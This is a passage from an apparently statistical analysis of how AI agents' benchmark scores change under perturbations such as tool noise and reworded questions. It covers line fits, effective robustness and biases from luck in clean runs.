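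If DeepSeek-V4-Flash likewise passed 22 tasks outright, its 264 matching perturbed attempts include 10 failures. The other 254 would have to lose an average of about 44% of their marks to bring the total down to 47%. If they had kept full marks, the model would have scored about 85%, which is 8 points above the line through the other nine models. We can't tell from the published figures whether the gap comes from partial credit, a different set of runs or a mistake, so the largest outlier in these data is poor evidence that this model is fragile.

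The same check nearly reproduces the published score for Toolathlon. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 7 clean tasks, so 84 of its 300 perturbed attempts were on tasks it had passed. The audit found failures in 20 of those 84, which leaves 64 successes in 300 attempts, or 21.3%. The published score is 21.4%, which means the model solved almost none of the perturbed versions of the 18 tasks it had failed.

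### Twenty-five configurations under noise

Wang and colleagues provide a larger set, with 25 configurations of 17 models. On τ²-bench with tool noise, the line is

P = 0.90 × C − 15.6,

with a correlation of 0.92. The typical distance from the line is 4.1 points, twice as large as on Toolathlon.

Variation between runs explains only part of this scatter. By itself, the published variation would put agents about 1.7 points from the line. Some agents therefore handle tool noise a few points better than others with the same clean score.

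OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case, at 9 points above the line, even though the researchers may have tuned the noise against it. o3 and GLM-4.5 with thinking both have a clean score of 70%, but under tool noise o3 scores 57% and GLM-4.5 scores 49%. At the other extreme, Qwen3-Max with thinking has the best clean score, 87%, but is 7 points below the line.

The advantage of o3 depends on the task and the noise. It is 6 points above the line for user noise on τ²-bench and for tool noise on VitaBench, 3 points above it for user noise on VitaBench, and 1 point below it on the search tasks. Across all configurations, residuals under tool noise correlate at 0.52 between τ²-bench and VitaBench, but only at 0.26 between τ²-bench and search and 0.14 between VitaBench and search. Effective robustness to tool noise may thus be a real trait of an agent in long interactions with users and tools, but it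 is only weakly related to the agent's robustness when searching for facts.

In the same scores, thinking models average 11 points higher than non-thinking models under tool noise on τ²-bench. In a linear fit with a common slope for both groups, the thinking models' higher clean scores account for 8 of these points. The remaining 3 are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of the thinking models' advantage under noise therefore comes from higher accuracy, and these results show no sign that thinking makes agents more fragile at a given accuracy.

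### Reworded questions on GAIA

Rabanser and colleagues define robustness as the perturbed score divided by the clean score, capped at 1. Multiplying this ratio by the clean score gives the perturbed score, unless the agent did better under perturbation and the ratio was capped. The *Robustness on GAIA* table on Princeton's public dashboard lists the clean score and the ratios for 12 agents. The ratios for reworded questions are the most useful, because several of the ratios for failed tools and changed interfaces are at the cap.

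For example, an agent with a clean score of 74.7% and a ratio of 0.94 must have scored about 70% on reworded questions, and one with 28.1% and a ratio of 0.63 about 18%. The line through all 12 agents is P = 1.00 × C − 7.0, which is very similar to the one on Toolathlon.

Robustness appears to improve with accuracy when measured by the relative drop, but not when measured by the absolute drop. The absolute drop has a correlation of −0.03 with the clean score, so stronger and weaker agents lose about the same number of points. The relative drop has a correlation of −0.57 with the clean score, and the six strongest agents lose 10% of their successes on average, while the six weakest lose 28%.

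Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA has a different table, with 15 agents. Agents with higher clean scores lose more points (a correlation of 0.40) but a smaller share of their score (−0.42). Neither correlation is statistically significant with 15 agents, but whether more capable agents appear more or less fragile still depends on which measure is reported.

Across the 13 agents in Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* table, the clean score correlates only weakly with the absolute drop (0.16) and the relative drop (−0.09). The weakest agent, which scores 32.1%, has a ratio of 1.00 for reworded instructions, while one that scores 42.3% has a ratio of 0.74.

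### Points lost and shares lost

The next table lists the fits. The last column gives the relative drop each fitted line predicts at the lowest and highest clean scores in its data, which is the drop an agent with zero effective robustness would have.

| Tasks and perturbation | Agents | Correlation | Slope | Intercept | Typical distance from the line | Relative drop on the line, weakest to strongest |
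|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon, 12 kinds | 10 | 0.97 | 1.04 | −7.6 | 2.0 | 59% to 18% |
| APEX-Agents, 12 kinds, without DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 | 0.86 | 1.05 | −16.1 | 9.7 | 35% to 13% |
| τ²-bench, tool noise | 25 | 0.92 | 0.90 | −15.6 | 4.1 | 43% to 28% |
| τ²-bench, user noise | 25 | 0.97 | 0.92 | −2.4 | 2.6 | 13% to 10% |
| VitaBench, tool noise | 25 | 0.91 | 0.97 | −8.4 | 3.6 | 36% to 19% |
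| VitaBench, user noise | 25 | 0.94 | 0.84 | −1.4 | 2.5 | 21% to 18% |
| Search, tool noise | 25 | 0.95 | 0.72 | +3.0 | 2.1 | 11% to 22% |
| GAIA, reworded questions | 12 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −7.0 | 3.5 | 34% to 9% |
| Web tasks, misleading charts | 13 | 0.16 | 0.14 | +32.2 | 7.1 | 33% to 49% |

In most rows, the clean score predicts the perturbed score well, but as with the image classifiers, the high correlations partly reflect a wide range of scores. On GAIA, the correlation is 0.99, yet agents are typically 3.5 points from the line, half the average loss of about 7 points. The clean score therefore predicts which agent will score higher on reworded questions better than it predicts how much a particular agent will lose.

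Whether stronger agents retain a larger share of their score depends on the benchmark and the type of noise. Weaker agents lose a much larger share than stronger ones on Toolathlon, on GAIA, and under tool noise in τ²-bench and VitaBench. Under user noise, weaker and stronger agents lose almost the same share. On the search tasks, stronger agents lose a larger share.

The search line, unlike the one on Toolathlon, is compatible with all agents having the same flip rates. Its intercept would mean 3% of each agent's failures become successes, and its slope of 0.72 would then mean 25% of successes become failures. Wang and colleagues report that one weak agent, DeepSeek-V3-0324, scores 21% on the clean search tasks and 22% with noise.

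Switching to a log-odds scale changes little on Toolathlon, where the correlation is 0.98 and the largest distance from the line is still 2.7 points. On APEX-Agents, the correlation is 0.69 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.89 without it. For tool noise on τ²-bench, the correlation is 0.90, slightly lower than with percentages, and the two most extreme agents move further from the line, with o3 at +11 and Qwen3-Max with thinking at −10. The shape of the relation remains uncertain. For example, without DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an equal loss in log-odds for every agent fits the APEX-Agents scores about as well as an equal loss in points.

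### Luck in the clean scores

In the study by Xu and colleagues, one extra success in the 25 clean attempts raises a model's clean score by 4 points, and the Toolathlon line then predicts about 4.2 more points under perturbation. If the extra success was luck, the model's effective robustness falls by 4.2 points. No model is that far from the line, so we can't treat the order of the ten residuals as a ranking of robustness.

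Chance error in a clean score can change the relative drop considerably. *ARE* (2025) reports that Claude-4 Sonnet scored 31.2 on agent tasks without noise, 35.0 with low noise and 23.8 with medium noise. Low noise is unlikely to have helped, so at least one of the first two scores is probably off by chance. The relative drop to the medium-noise score is 24% from 31.2 and 32% from 35.0.

Luck also makes a fitted line too flat. Agents with high clean scores are more likely to have been lucky, and their perturbed scores don't share this luck. If V is the variance of the agents' true clean scores and N is the variance that luck adds, then on average

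fitted slope ≈ true slope × V / (V + N).

This is regression to the mean. It makes the best agents look less robust than they are and the worst agents look more robust.

Luck probably affected the Toolathlon scores less than the design would lead one to expect. If every clean attempt had a 25% chance of success, luck alone would give the scores a standard deviation of 8.7 points, more than the 8.0-point spread among the ten models, and the clean scores would predict almost nothing. But the models are only about 2 points from the line, so luck can't have shifted the clean scores by much more than 2 points. Agents apparently solve most of these tasks either nearly always or almost never, which would also explain why DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no new successes.

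With 2 points of luck, the true slope on Toolathlon would be about 1.11 and the intercept about −9. The correction makes the intercept more negative, so luck can't explain why weaker agents lose a larger share. In Wang and colleagues' data, where each clean score averages four runs, the same correction raises the slope for tool noise on τ²-bench only from 0.90 to 0.92.

The outside capability index that Xu and colleagues use is another check, because luck in the clean runs can't affect it. For each extra point on the index, models score 0.43 points higher on clean Toolathlon tasks and 0.50 points higher on perturbed ones. The ratio gives a slope of 1.18, steeper than the fitted 1.04, as we would expect if luck had flattened the fitted line. But this estimate is very imprecise, because there are only ten models and the index has a correlation of only 0.43 with their clean scores.

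The formula accounts only for random variation between runs. Choosing a different 25 of Toolathlon's 79 tasks would also change the scores. Xu and colleagues kept the tasks for which every clean and perturbed run finished within their computing budget. The line may differ on the tasks they left out, particularly if those take longer and give an agent more chances to make mistakes.

### Correlations built into the measures

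The absolute drop, C − P, includes the clean score C, so plotting the drop against C partly plots C against itself. Even if C and P were uncorrelated and had equal variance, the correlation between C and C − P would be 0.71.

For the misleading charts, the correlation between clean score and points lost across the 13 agents is 0.69. Given how much the two scores vary, we would expect a correlation of about 0.74 even if the perturbed score were unrelated to the clean one. The correlation therefore shows only that perturbed scores don't rise much with clean scores, which is already clear from the line's slope of 0.14. It is not strong evidence that better agents are more fragile.

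The relative drop has the same problem, since lucky clean runs make strong agents look fragile. On Toolathlon and GAIA, the relative drop gets smaller as the clean score rises, so this bias can't have created the pattern and may have made it look weaker.

Researchers can prevent the same luck from affecting both axes by running the clean tasks at least twice. They can use one set of runs to place each agent on the horizontal axis and the other to calculate its drop. Luck in the first set will still flatten the fitted line.

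### Few and related models

The 25 configurations tested by Wang and colleagues cover only 17 models, because eight appear twice, with and without thinking. The two entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro never differ by more than a point. After averaging each pair, the correlation for tool noise on τ²-bench is still 0.92 and o3 is still 9 points above the line, so the duplicates didn't create the trend. They do make the usual error bars too narrow, because those assume independent agents. The ten models tested by Xu and colleagues include three pairs from the same developers, which may share training data and behavior.

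Each of these lines is also fitted to the agents it is used to judge. Every agent pulls the line towards itself, especially if its clean score is far from the average, which makes its effective robustness look smaller. Comparing each agent with a line fitted only to the others avoids this.

| Agent and test | Effective robustness, agent included in the fit | Effective robustness, agent left out |
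|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, Toolathlon | +2.2 | +3.7 |
| o3, τ²-bench with tool noise | +9.5 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3-Max with thinking, τ²-bench with tool noise | −6.9 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, APEX-Agents | −22 | −30 |

On Toolathlon, the largest distance from the line is still only 3.7 points after this correction. But these data include no equivalent of the standard models that Taori and colleagues used as a reference set. Developers rarely disclose whether they trained an agent on failing tools or misleading instructions, so the lines may already include the benefit of such training.
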